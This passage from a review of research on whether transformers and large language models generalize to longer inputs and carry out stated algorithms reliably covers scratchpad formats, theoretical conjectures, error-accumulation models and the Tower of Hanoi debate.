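For each value the model wrote, Dziri and colleagues checked whether the full computation leading to it from the original input had appeared in training. On multiplication and the optimisation problem, it had appeared much more often when the model's final answer was right. The model also got some products of a four-digit and a two-digit number right, a size not included in that training, but 82.3% of those right answers came with at least one error in the working. Dziri and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised many such products from its earlier training, although there are 810,000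 of them.

Dziri and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is a correlation. Smaller problems share more of their computation with the training data, but they also give a model fewer chances to make a mistake, so a model that followed the rule imperfectly could show some of the same pattern. Dziri and colleagues also note that writing out the steps differently might give different results.

They went further and argued that generating one token at a time is a fundamental obstacle to solving such problems. That has not held up well as a forecast. In their tests, GPT-4 got only 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, gave ten recent models products of numbers with up to 20 digits, and GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon got every one right. But this doesn't measure length generalization, because we don't know how long the products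 in the models' training data were.

Small models trained from scratch avoid that uncertainty. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, trained models with about 10.6 million parameters to add, using four formats:

| Format | What the model writes for 128+367 |
|---|---|
| Plain | The answer, 495 |
| Reversed | The answer with the ones digit first, 594 |
| Simplified scratchpad | The digit and carry for each column, then 495 |
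| Detailed scratchpad | The digits left, the sum 8+7+0=15 and so on for each column, then 495 |

Reversing the answer makes addition easier to learn, because the first digit written then depends on only two input digits. Each more detailed training format reduced the number of examples a model needed to learn addition perfectly, while models trained on the plain format never reached 100%. But learning quickly at the trained lengths didn't give the models a general method. When Lee and colleagues left one length out of the training data, the model struggled with that length. If the model can add both shorter and longer numbers, unfamiliar positions and accumulated errors can't explain its failure at a length in between.

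A model also doesn't necessarily learn digits in the order it writes them. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports that small transformers adding four numbers learned the digits in a different order from the one people use, even when the models wrote the ones digit first.

### Short programs for the next token

Transformers can sometimes generalize to much longer inputs than those they were trained on, without any special design. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, trained one from scratch to count from one number to another. Given 2 and 5, it should write 2, 3, 4, 5. After training on sequences of up to 50 numbers, it was nearly perfect on sequences of 100.

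A simple procedure for choosing the next token is to read the two endpoints and the last number written, then stop if that number equals the upper endpoint and otherwise add one. It never uses the number of steps taken so far. A transformer can also carry it out easily, and Zhou, Bradley and colleagues think this ease is what matters. They took RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, and restricted it to operations that seem easy to learn. Each line of the restricted version, RASP-L, fits into at most one layer, and the language has no loops or branches.

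Their conjecture is that a transformer will probably generalize to longer inputs if three conditions hold:

- One setting of the network's weights can choose the right next token at every length.
- A short RASP-L program can express that choice.
- The training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fits them but fails on longer inputs.

This helps explain when a scratchpad should work. Writing out the steps supplies the loop that RASP-L lacks, but each step must be simple, including finding the next bit or digit. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues redesigned the inputs and scratchpads for parity and addition with this in mind, and their models then generalized to longer problems. The researchers also found a scratchpad that made another task harder.

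The conjecture fits most of the successes and failures they examined, but failing to find a short program doesn't prove that none exists. They also present it as a way to predict behaviour and don't claim that the weights implement the program. Even if the conjecture is correct, length generalization wouldn't identify the procedure the network uses. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) studies addition, parity and copying, for which it says no RASP-L program is known. Its network is built to repeat its layers, with more repetitions for longer problems.

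Researchers have more recently tried to prove which tasks allow length generalization. Huang, Yang and others developed a framework that uses a related language called C-RASP, and *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) describes it as the most predictive so far. Researchers restate a task as recognising strings that fit a pattern, then prove whether a C-RASP program can recognise those strings.

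A model may not learn a program in training even if one exists. According to the same paper, no general method can calculate how much training is enough for every C-RASP task. Researchers have proved bounds for a version with limited numerical precision, but these bounds are exponential. A model that fails after training on 20-digit sums might therefore have succeeded after training on 30-digit sums.

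### One sum in two formats

Kasliwal (2026), in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, used a scratchpad that splits numbers by place value:

`482 + 357 = 400 + 300 + 80 + 50 + 2 + 7 = 700 + 130 + 9 = 839`

Here is the same sum in a format where each line follows from the one before:

| Digits left | Carry | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|
| 482 and 357 | 0 | none |
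| 48 and 35 | 0 | 9 |
| 4 and 3 | 1 | 39 |
| none | 0 | 839 |

Both formats are correct, and a person could extend either to larger numbers. But in the place-value format, longer numbers require steps that never appeared in training. For example, 4826+3578 becomes 7000+1300+90+14, so the model has to write thousands for the first time and add four numbers in the last step instead of three. It also doesn't write down the carries in that step. The column format only needs another line of the same kind, with at most two digits and a carry to add.

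Kasliwal trained two small transformers on place-value sums of two- and three-digit numbers. By the end of training, one solved 510 of 514 new sums in this range, but neither model solved any of the 486 four-digit sums. The format alone makes this failure likely, but it may not be the only cause. The tokenizer treats many two- and three-digit numbers as single tokens and splits four-digit numbers irregularly, and each model was trained only once.

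The subtraction results also suggest that working by columns isn't enough for success on longer inputs. The scratchpad went from right to left, naming the ones, tens and hundreds, but one of the models got only 8 of 483 four-digit problems right. The training scratchpads never needed to name a thousands column.

In multiplication, the final step gets larger as the inputs get longer, and it caused errors even at trained lengths. For 983×43, the model wrote all six partial products correctly but added them up to 43,992 instead of 42,269. Kasliwal suggests writing the total after each addition, so that each step would add only two numbers.

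The column format still requires the model to copy longer lists as the numbers grow, and copying was already the main source of error in algorithmic prompting. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024) treats a scratchpad as a series of copies, each with a small change, much as a Turing machine changes one symbol on its tape at a time. Earlier work had shown that transformers can copy strings longer than those in training if they have a suitable positional encoding, the signal that marks each token's position. The paper proposes combining such an encoding with the copy-based scratchpad, so that learning to copy at any length makes the rest of the procedure work at any length.

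*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) describes an inductive scratchpad, in which the model computes each new state from the previous one alone. For addition, the model puts each new digit at the front of the answer and drops a symbol from the end, so the answer field stays the same length.

The model still needs to find the next two digits to add. The paper tested two layouts, one with spaces placed at random in the input and one that shifts the numbers along. The shifting layout generalized much further but required a more specific arrangement of the input. Some of the improvement therefore comes from the designer making the right digits easier to find.

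Other researchers give the network this information through its positional encoding. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024) starts from the hypothesis that models lose track of each digit's position within its number. For parity, multiplication and sums of several numbers, *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) combines scratchpads with position coupling, which gives related tokens matching positions.

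*Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2025) reports that such methods had let transformers handle inputs two or three times as long as those they were trained on, with high but imperfect accuracy. This is evidence that the models reuse their steps, but it falls well short of showing that they learned a procedure that works at every length.

### A hundreds digit that was only a carry

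A failure can come from several causes at once. In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, Shintani (2026) separated some of them by training very small transformers to add without a scratchpad. The training data contained all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. These sums covered all 200 combinations of two digits and a carry, so the models weren't missing any single-column facts, whereas Hu and colleagues' model was.

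A model failed at addition when only the layout of the sums changed. It got 92% of sums right when they were written as 49+07=056, but only 0.08% of the same sums when they were written as 049+007=0056. The extra zeros don't change the addition, so this failure doesn't show whether the model could carry. When the training data included sums in the longer layout, accuracy on them rose to 44%.

A different problem then appeared in genuine three-digit sums. When you add two-digit numbers, the hundreds digit of the answer is 1 if the tens column carries and 0 if it doesn't. The model can get every training example right by treating this position as a marker for the carry, without learning that it can also hold a 5 or an 8. On three-digit sums, the model strongly favoured the digit that would mark a carry. Training on examples aimed at this mistake reversed the preference, but training on the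 same amount of extra ordinary data didn't.

After this repair, the model often got the first two digits of the answer right but the last two wrong. More targeted examples reduced those errors, leaving mistakes mostly in the tens digit. In a larger model, a final set of examples raised accuracy on the hardest sums from 66% to 82%. These later scores no longer test generalization from two-digit sums, because the researcher was supplying what the model lacked. But they show that a model may fail at three-digit addition in several different ways.

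The carry marker is also an example of what the third RASP-L condition is meant to exclude, a simpler rule that fits the training data perfectly. Testing on more two-digit sums wouldn't reveal it. Shintani found that a table of column rules taken from 80% of the two-digit sums correctly solved all the rest.

### How a wrong procedure can pass

A model that succeeds on inputs much longer than its training examples can still fail on short ones. Papazov and colleagues describe earlier tests of the Neural GPU, a network that learned binary addition and multiplication from examples of up to 20 digits. A few of the trained models handled random numbers of 2,000 digits, but every model failed on some highly regular inputs with only a few digits.

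Whether a model generalized at all also depended heavily on the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random parts of training. Anil and colleagues similarly found that parity models with the same design and training data, and about the same error at the trained lengths, performed very differently on longer strings when only settings such as the learning rate changed. Since a single training run may be lucky or unlucky, it is weak evidence of what models usually learn from the method.

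Random numbers can make a test look more demanding than it is. Suppose a model adds without a scratchpad and fails when a carry must pass through six consecutive columns that each total 9. Fewer than one in 20,000 random pairs of 100-digit numbers would contain such a carry. A scratchpad removes that difficulty but can introduce others. If a model found its place by searching for the digits it had just used, it would usually succeed on random numbers but could lose its place in a row of sevens.

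Papazov and colleagues therefore included numbers made of one repeated digit in their tests. Their model, which isn't a transformer, reads one cell of a grid, writes a symbol and moves to a neighbouring cell, while keeping a small internal state. They trained it on complete traces of 225 decimal sums with at most three digits. It made no errors in their tests on numbers of up to 2,450 digits, the length at which the computer ran out of memory.

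This is very strong length generalization, and the model's design helps explain it, since the network reads only one cell at each step, however long the sum is. But the tests at each length used only ten random pairs and 100 pairs with repeated digits. Papazov and colleagues also point out that no general procedure can determine whether two agents of this kind always behave the same way, so they have to rely on tests to gain confidence that their model matches the one that produced the traces.

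For models that read their own earlier steps, Mohsenvand proves that no finite set of tests is enough. The proof constructs a model that looks up the right answer at every step but also has an attention head that favours a wrong one. Let $R$ be the lead that the lookup gives the right answer, $M$ the length of the longest test, $n$ the number of tokens so far and $k$ the number of those that the head counts. The head adds this amount to the wrong answer's score:

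$$\frac{4Rk}{3M + 5 + n}$$

Suppose the longest test has 100 tokens and the head counts all of them. The head adds at most $400R/405$, slightly less than $R$, so the model gives the right answer. At 102 tokens, it adds $408R/407$, which is more than $R$, and the model gives the wrong answer. If you extend the tests to 1,000 tokens, you can construct another model that passes them and fails on longer inputs.

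The theorem shows only that passing tests up to some length can't rule out such failures. It doesn't estimate how often they happen, because nobody has shown that training produces a model like this.

*Sketchpad* avoids the problem by limiting the input to each step. Mohsenvand fine-tuned a vision-language model with 0.8 billion parameters to do arithmetic on a grid. At each step, the model receives an instruction and an image of three cells, such as two digits and a carry, and outputs the results and the next operation. An ordinary program writes them down and moves to the next three cells. The model's input doesn't include its earlier steps, so its behaviour depends only on the current view, and the number of possible views is finite.

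Addition has 242 such views and the whole system has 2,446. The trained model passed all of them, whereas the original model passed only 12. If the surrounding program is also correct, the system must be right on sums of any length. Checking every view can also cover cases that long tests miss. Nine sums of 4 to 1,024 digits used only 202 of the 242 addition views. The other 40 are presumably those where one number has run out of digits and the other hasn't.

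However, the conventional program finds the digits and moves from column to column, which are the parts Anil and colleagues' models had difficulty with. The proof therefore covers only the rule for each step, not how to keep track of position.

A model that gets every possible sum right may still not use the stated rule. Long addition says to carry 1 when a column totals ten or more. You could instead compare the digit you have just written with the top digit in the column, and carry 1 if the written digit is smaller, or if the two are equal and a carry came in. For 8+5 you write 3, which is smaller than 8, so you carry. The two rules agree for every pair of digits, with or without an incoming carry, so you can't tell from a model's answers which one it uses, however long the sums are.

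A model that succeeds on inputs much longer than those in its training, both regular and random, is probably applying the same rule at each step over the range tested. Identifying that rule requires interventions inside the network, because it can't be determined from the model's answers alone.

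## What do the errors in long runs show?

Every extra step in a long run is another chance to make a mistake, even for a model that applies the stated rule each time. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$, wherever the step comes in the run and whatever happened before it. The probability of completing $t$ steps without a mistake is then $p^t$, and the model succeeds half the time at a length of

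$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

If errors are independent and step accuracy is 0.99, a model has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 0.999, the figure is about 693 steps, so an improvement that would be hard to detect on a test of single steps makes the runs ten times longer.

A model that follows a procedure with occasional random slips should stay close to this curve. If it doesn't, its errors probably depend on something besides the current step, and this can help explain how it computes the steps.

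### Keeping a running total

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, asked models to keep a running total. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a value from −99 to 99. At each turn the model receives a word, looks up its value and adds it to the total. If the total is 40 and the next word is worth −7, the model should answer 33. The prompt supplies the values and the order of the steps, so the model only has to carry out the steps.

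In the test, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters had to give each total without showing any working. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. If accuracy were the same at every step, it would have to be about 95.5% to produce that result, which is hard to reconcile with a nearly perfect first turn.

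Sinha and colleagues also measured the accuracy of each turn. They counted a turn as right if the model correctly updated its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so an early mistake didn't make every later turn count as wrong. Accuracy still fell as the run went on.

Accuracy could fall over a long run because the text gets longer or because it contains more of the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. When all the earlier answers were correct, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, while models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. Adding errors to the earlier answers lowered accuracy at turn 100 for models of every size, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

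Under the stated algorithm, the new total depends only on the last total and the value of the next word. Whether the total at turn 40 was right should not affect how the model computes the step at turn 100. Since it does, the model must be using parts of the text that the algorithm ignores.

A likely reason is that these models learned to predict how a text continues, and a text full of wrong sums will probably continue with another one. The same tendency lets a model learn from worked examples, and it may have contributed to the collapse when Zhou and colleagues planted an error in every step of their addition prompt. Keeping only the most recent turns in the text reduced the problem. Asking the models to check their earlier totals had mixed results, because the checks used up space and introduced new mistakes.

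Qwen3 models that reason in writing before each answer didn't self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less inclined to continue a pattern of errors. The software also removes their reasoning from earlier turns, and the reasoning the researchers inspected didn't refer back to earlier answers. If these models re-added all the values, they were robust because they didn't use their earlier totals as the state.

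### How long the runs get

The researchers then gave models many words in a single turn and looked for the longest list they could add up at least 80% of the time. Without written working, none of the models tested, including the 670-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, managed more than six words. Models that reasoned first did far better. The last column below shows the constant step accuracy that would give 80% success at each length.

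| Model | Words added | Equivalent step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

Newer models have replaced all four, so the lengths are out of date. The step accuracies are also useful only for comparing the models, because the test scored the final sum and a model can add a list in any order. For example, it could add the values in groups and never write the running total. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that a network could in theory do much of this addition in parallel. They repeated the test with products of two-by-two matrices, which are believed to need more serial steps. Models again did far better with written reasoning, and without it they couldn't multiply even two matrices.

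### Noise that builds up out of sight

*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) offers a different explanation for errors in long runs. At each step of long addition, the model should attend only to two digits and a carry. The paper suggests that the model also attends slightly to irrelevant tokens, and that the resulting errors add up as the text gets longer. While the internal error is small, the model still writes the correct token, because that token remains the closest match. Once the error passes a threshold, the model writes a wrong token.

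To turn this into a formula, they consider the largest internal error in a run. They assume that it is spread over $q$ directions, roughly one for each plausible wrong token, with a random normally distributed amount in each. They also assume that its typical size grows in proportion to the length of the task, $c$. The probability that the error stays below the threshold throughout, and so that the whole output is right, is

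$$a = \frac{\gamma\left(\frac{q}{2}, \frac{q}{2rc^2}\right)}{\Gamma\left(\frac{q}{2}\right)}, \qquad \gamma(x,y) = \int_0^y u^{x-1}e^{-u}\,du$$

Here $r$ measures the noise per token, and $\Gamma(x)$ is the same integral taken to infinity. Researchers find $q$ and $r$ by fitting the formula to a model's results on one task. When $q$ is 2, the formula simplifies to

$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

The table compares this curve, with $r$ set to 0.0001, to a constant step accuracy that gives the same success rate at length 100.

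| Length | Accumulating noise | Constant step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |

When noise accumulates, accuracy stays high for longer and then drops more steeply. The noise grows smoothly throughout, so a sudden drop in accuracy need not mean that the model has lost the ability to do the task.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks, including reversing lists, multiplication and binary addition, with about 200,000 prompts. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all with written reasoning switched on. The formula fitted well in nearly every case, but they report that assuming independent errors with a constant probability did not give a good fit.

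The good fits are weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism, because the researchers didn't look inside the models. They also tried a version in which the errors at different tokens are unrelated, which replaces $c^2$ with $c$. It fitted equally well when averaged over all tasks and models. They preferred $c^2$ because it gave values of $q$ easier to interpret as a number of plausible wrong tokens.

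One experiment supports the idea that irrelevant tokens cause errors. The researchers prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to multiply numbers by first turning them into polynomials, so that 34 becomes 3x + 4 and each digit has a label for its place. With this prompt, Flash did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with the ordinary one. But the new prompt also split the multiplication into smaller steps, so the labels may not fully explain the result.

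### Addition with and without a prescribed algorithm

The formula failed completely in one case, when Gemini 2.5 Pro added two decimal numbers of equal length. The prompt did not specify a method, and accuracy varied erratically with the number of digits. The formula is based on the assumption that the model works the same way at every length, but Raju and Netrapalli suspected that Pro was switching between methods.

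They therefore wrote a prompt that prescribes a procedure and avoids the word "addition", to discourage the model from falling back on what it had learned. For 123 and 4567, the model has to produce these lines:

| Step | Output |
|---|---|
| Split each number into digits | [1,2,3] and [4,5,6,7] |
| Reverse the lists | [3,2,1] and [7,6,5,4] |
| Pair the digits, filling gaps with 0 | (3,7), (2,6), (1,5), (0,4) |
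| Add each pair | [10, 8, 6, 4] |
| Carry from left to right | [0, 9, 6, 4] |
| Reverse the list | [4, 6, 9, 0] |
| Join the digits | 4690 |

With this prompt, Pro's results fitted the curve, so the prompt changed how Pro's errors depended on length. We would expect this if the model had used several methods before and used only one with the prompt.

But a good fit can't distinguish the stated algorithm from some other method that the model uses consistently. Flash and DeepSeek R1 also fitted the curve on plain addition, where nobody had prescribed a procedure. The models wrote out the intermediate lines, but the researchers scored only the final sum. A model could have found the sum while reasoning and then filled in the lines to match.

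The fitted value of $q$ for Pro was also only 0.56, which is hard to interpret as a number of wrong alternatives. The evidence for a single method would be stronger if the researchers had checked every line, or changed one to see whether the answer changed accordingly.

The prescribed procedure does seem to have made the other two models more reliable. According to their fitted curves, DeepSeek R1 gets half its plain sums right at about 19 digits, and Flash at about 20. With the procedure, they get half right at about 36 and 27 digits, respectively. This gain has more than one possible explanation, since the longer output also gives the model more room to work.

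### Traces that stop early

Some long runs fail because the model leaves steps out. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models two numbers and a list of 5 to 95 steps such as "S5 = S4 / S2", each combining earlier results. On average, the models' first answer was right 63% of the time with 5 steps and 20% with 95.

The models also performed worse when a line needed a result from further back. Average accuracy was about 24 percentage points lower at the longest range than at the shortest.

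A single constant step accuracy that gives 63% at 5 steps would give only about 0.02% at 95. The average at 95 steps can be higher than this without any model becoming more accurate as the runs get longer, because the average combines very different models. For example, half of them could have a constant step accuracy of 99% and the other half 80%.

| Steps | Models at 99% per step | Models at 80% per step | Average |
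|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 33% | 64% |
| 95 | 38% | practically 0% | 19% |

This nearly reproduces the reported averages. The weak models lower the score at 5 steps, and the strong ones account for almost all the success at 95 steps. The study's models did differ this much. Mistral 7B and Olmo 3 7B had very low accuracy at every length.

Missing answers distort the calculation too. Panda and colleagues marked an output wrong if it had no answer between the required tags. If a model sometimes omits the tags even on short lists, the formula counts those failures as mistakes in the steps and predicts far too many mistakes at 95 steps. The share of outputs with a readable answer also fell by 25 percentage points between 5 and 95 steps.

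The researchers also counted the numbered steps in each output. Most of the models wrote too few steps more often on longer lists. For Qwen3-4B, the share of outputs with exactly the right number of steps fell by 54 percentage points between the shortest and longest lists, almost entirely because more outputs had too few. A model that stops after 60 of 95 steps may have done those 60 correctly, but it has not finished the procedure.

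The count relied on labels such as "Step 12", so it would miss steps written in another format, and it didn't measure whether the steps were correct. OpenAI's open model with 120 billion parameters often answered without visible steps.

Some answers may also be wrong even though the model followed the steps. Results in the multiplication tasks spanned more than 190 orders of magnitude, and the scoring compared answers after rounding to three decimal places. A model that performed the right operations but rounded an enormous number would be marked wrong. Accuracy on addition and subtraction was about 35 percentage points higher than on multiplication and division.

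### Correcting the state at every step

*Closed-Loop Graph Algorithm Execution with Small Language Models* (Podstawski, 2026) compares single steps with complete runs of standard algorithms on graphs, which are networks of points joined by edges. At each step, the model reads the graph and the current state, then chooses one action. An ordinary program applies the action and writes the next state.

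Podstawski fine-tuned two models, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, on each of six algorithms separately and tested them on 150 new graphs of 20 to 30 points. A run took about 25 steps. Podstawski measured step accuracy by asking the model for its next action at every state of a correct run, so its mistakes never changed its later inputs. The same test gives the number of corrections needed to keep a run correct.

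The table shows the results for the smaller model, a version of Llama. The fourth column gives the success rate we would expect from the step accuracy if errors were independent.

| Algorithm | Step accuracy | Complete runs right | Expected if errors were independent | Corrections per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 99.9% | 97.3% | 97% | 0.03 |
| Depth-first search | 99.8% | 96.0% | 96% | 0.04 |
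| Colouring | 98.8% | 80.0% | 73% | 0.31 |
| Prim | 93.9% | 41.3% | 21% | 1.49 |
| Borůvka | 92.7% | 21.3% | 16% | 1.79 |
| Dijkstra | 83.5% | 13.3% | 1% | 4.19 |

The two searches visit every point they can reach, and colouring gives neighbouring points different colours. The other three algorithms repeatedly compare numbers attached to the edges to find the shortest routes or the connections with the lowest total.

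Podstawski emphasises the gap between step accuracy and the success rate of complete runs, which is 71 percentage points for Borůvka's algorithm. As the paper also notes, some gap is inevitable because a run succeeds only if every step is right. Complete runs succeeded about as often as independent errors would predict, or more often, so these totals can be explained without assuming that the model gets worse after its own mistakes.

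More runs can be right than independent errors would predict if the errors are concentrated in a few difficult graphs. The other model, a version of Qwen, had a step accuracy of 97.0% on breadth-first search. With independent errors, fewer than half of its runs would be right, but 95.3% were. Some mistakes may also leave the result unchanged, since the scoring for Prim's and Borůvka's algorithms compared only the final set of edges. A model could choose the right edges in a different order and still pass.

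This setup also leaves less opportunity for self-conditioning than the running totals did. The model's input includes the current state but not its past answers, so an earlier mistake can affect the model only by changing that state.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known argument over long runs is about a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks, this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, so seven disks need 127 moves and ten need 1,023.

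In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models that reason before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. They ran 25 attempts at each puzzle size and allowed these two models up to 64,000 tokens. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to almost zero, and the models began to write less reasoning despite having plenty of tokens left. Giving them the Tower of Hanoi algorithm didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models have limits in exact computation and fail to use explicit algorithms.

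*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) objects that the Tower of Hanoi tests risk exceeding the models' output limits. (Another version of the paper, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), credits Claude Opus with most of the writing.) A user called Lisan al Galib, quoted in *give me a reason ing model*, reran the original prompts and found that each move takes about ten tokens. At that rate, 14 disks need about 164,000 tokens, more than any of the models could produce.

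This makes failures on the largest puzzles uninformative, but it doesn't explain the earlier ones. The solution for eight disks takes only about 2,600 tokens to write out, and *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports that success plummeted after five or six disks. Reasoning also uses tokens, but the models were writing less of it by then. The user who reran the prompts noticed that above about seven disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stated the algorithm and then listed the moves without first working through them.

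That behaviour closely fits the explain–execute gap. A list of moves also makes a poor scratchpad because it doesn't record which disks are on which peg. To choose the next move, the model has to work out the current position from everything it has written or rely on a pattern in the moves.

The objection to the River Crossing puzzle is more decisive. In this puzzle, pairs of people cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. The boat held three people in the larger versions, which makes the puzzle impossible with six or more pairs. Failing to solve an impossible puzzle doesn't show a weakness in the model. The mistake doesn't affect the Tower of Hanoi, which always has a solution.

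*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* also recommends accepting answers in other forms. In a preliminary test, several models wrote a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, with very high accuracy and in under 5,000 tokens. This shows that they could state the algorithm, but not that they could carry it out, because a computer would run the program.

The result with the supplied algorithm also has a simple explanation. The puzzle is a standard programming exercise, and Sinha and colleagues point out that the models follow the correct plan for many moves before they fail. If a model already knows the plan, repeating it in the prompt won't make each move more reliable. *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, a critique of the original study, warns more generally against overlooking such mundane explanations.

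Raju and Netrapalli ran a cleaner test as one of their eight tasks. They kept the Tower of Hanoi puzzle at ten disks and asked for only the first part of the solution, so they could vary the length without changing the puzzle. They labelled the disks in random order so that memorised solutions wouldn't work, and gave the model a rule for working out each move. To find which disk to move, the model writes the move number in binary and finds the last 1. Move 12 is 1100, where the last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves.

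Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, following the researchers' curve. In the fit, accuracy halves at about 130 moves for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70 for Flash and 37 for DeepSeek R1. Length alone can therefore produce a collapse on this puzzle, even with the rule in the prompt. The researchers take the fit as evidence that small random errors caused the collapse, rather than a failure of reasoning. But both sides could accept that these models stated a correct procedure and didn't carry it out reliably.

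### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They used language models for every move, but each call covered only one move, and its prompt contained only what that move required. A program extracted the chosen move and the new state from the response, then put that state into the prompt for the next move.

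Even 99.9% accuracy on each move would be hopeless over a million moves, so the system also takes votes. It asks for the same move repeatedly until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other. If the right answer comes up with probability $p$ and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

The table applies this to a model that gets 99% of single moves right.

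| Lead required | Wrong moves after voting | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 100 | practically 0% |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically 0% |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

The system can do this because it votes on each small step. If it voted on complete solutions, almost every candidate would contain a mistake, and hardly any two would match. Meyerson and colleagues report that fairly small models without special training in reasoning were good enough.

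As with the dynamic scratchpad, this design guarantees that the run depends on its written steps. But an ordinary program runs the loop and stores the state, so the run isn't evidence that a language model could manage a million steps by itself.

The calculation assumes that repeated attempts fail independently, which is not always true. Sinha and colleagues found that voting at each turn improved their running totals only slightly. Their models still saw the whole history, so repeated attempts may have shared the same source of error. Meyerson and colleagues try to limit shared errors by discarding responses with warning signs such as a malformed answer, reasoning that a response with the wrong format probably contains other errors too. But if a model favours the wrong move in a particular state, voting makes that mistake more likely.
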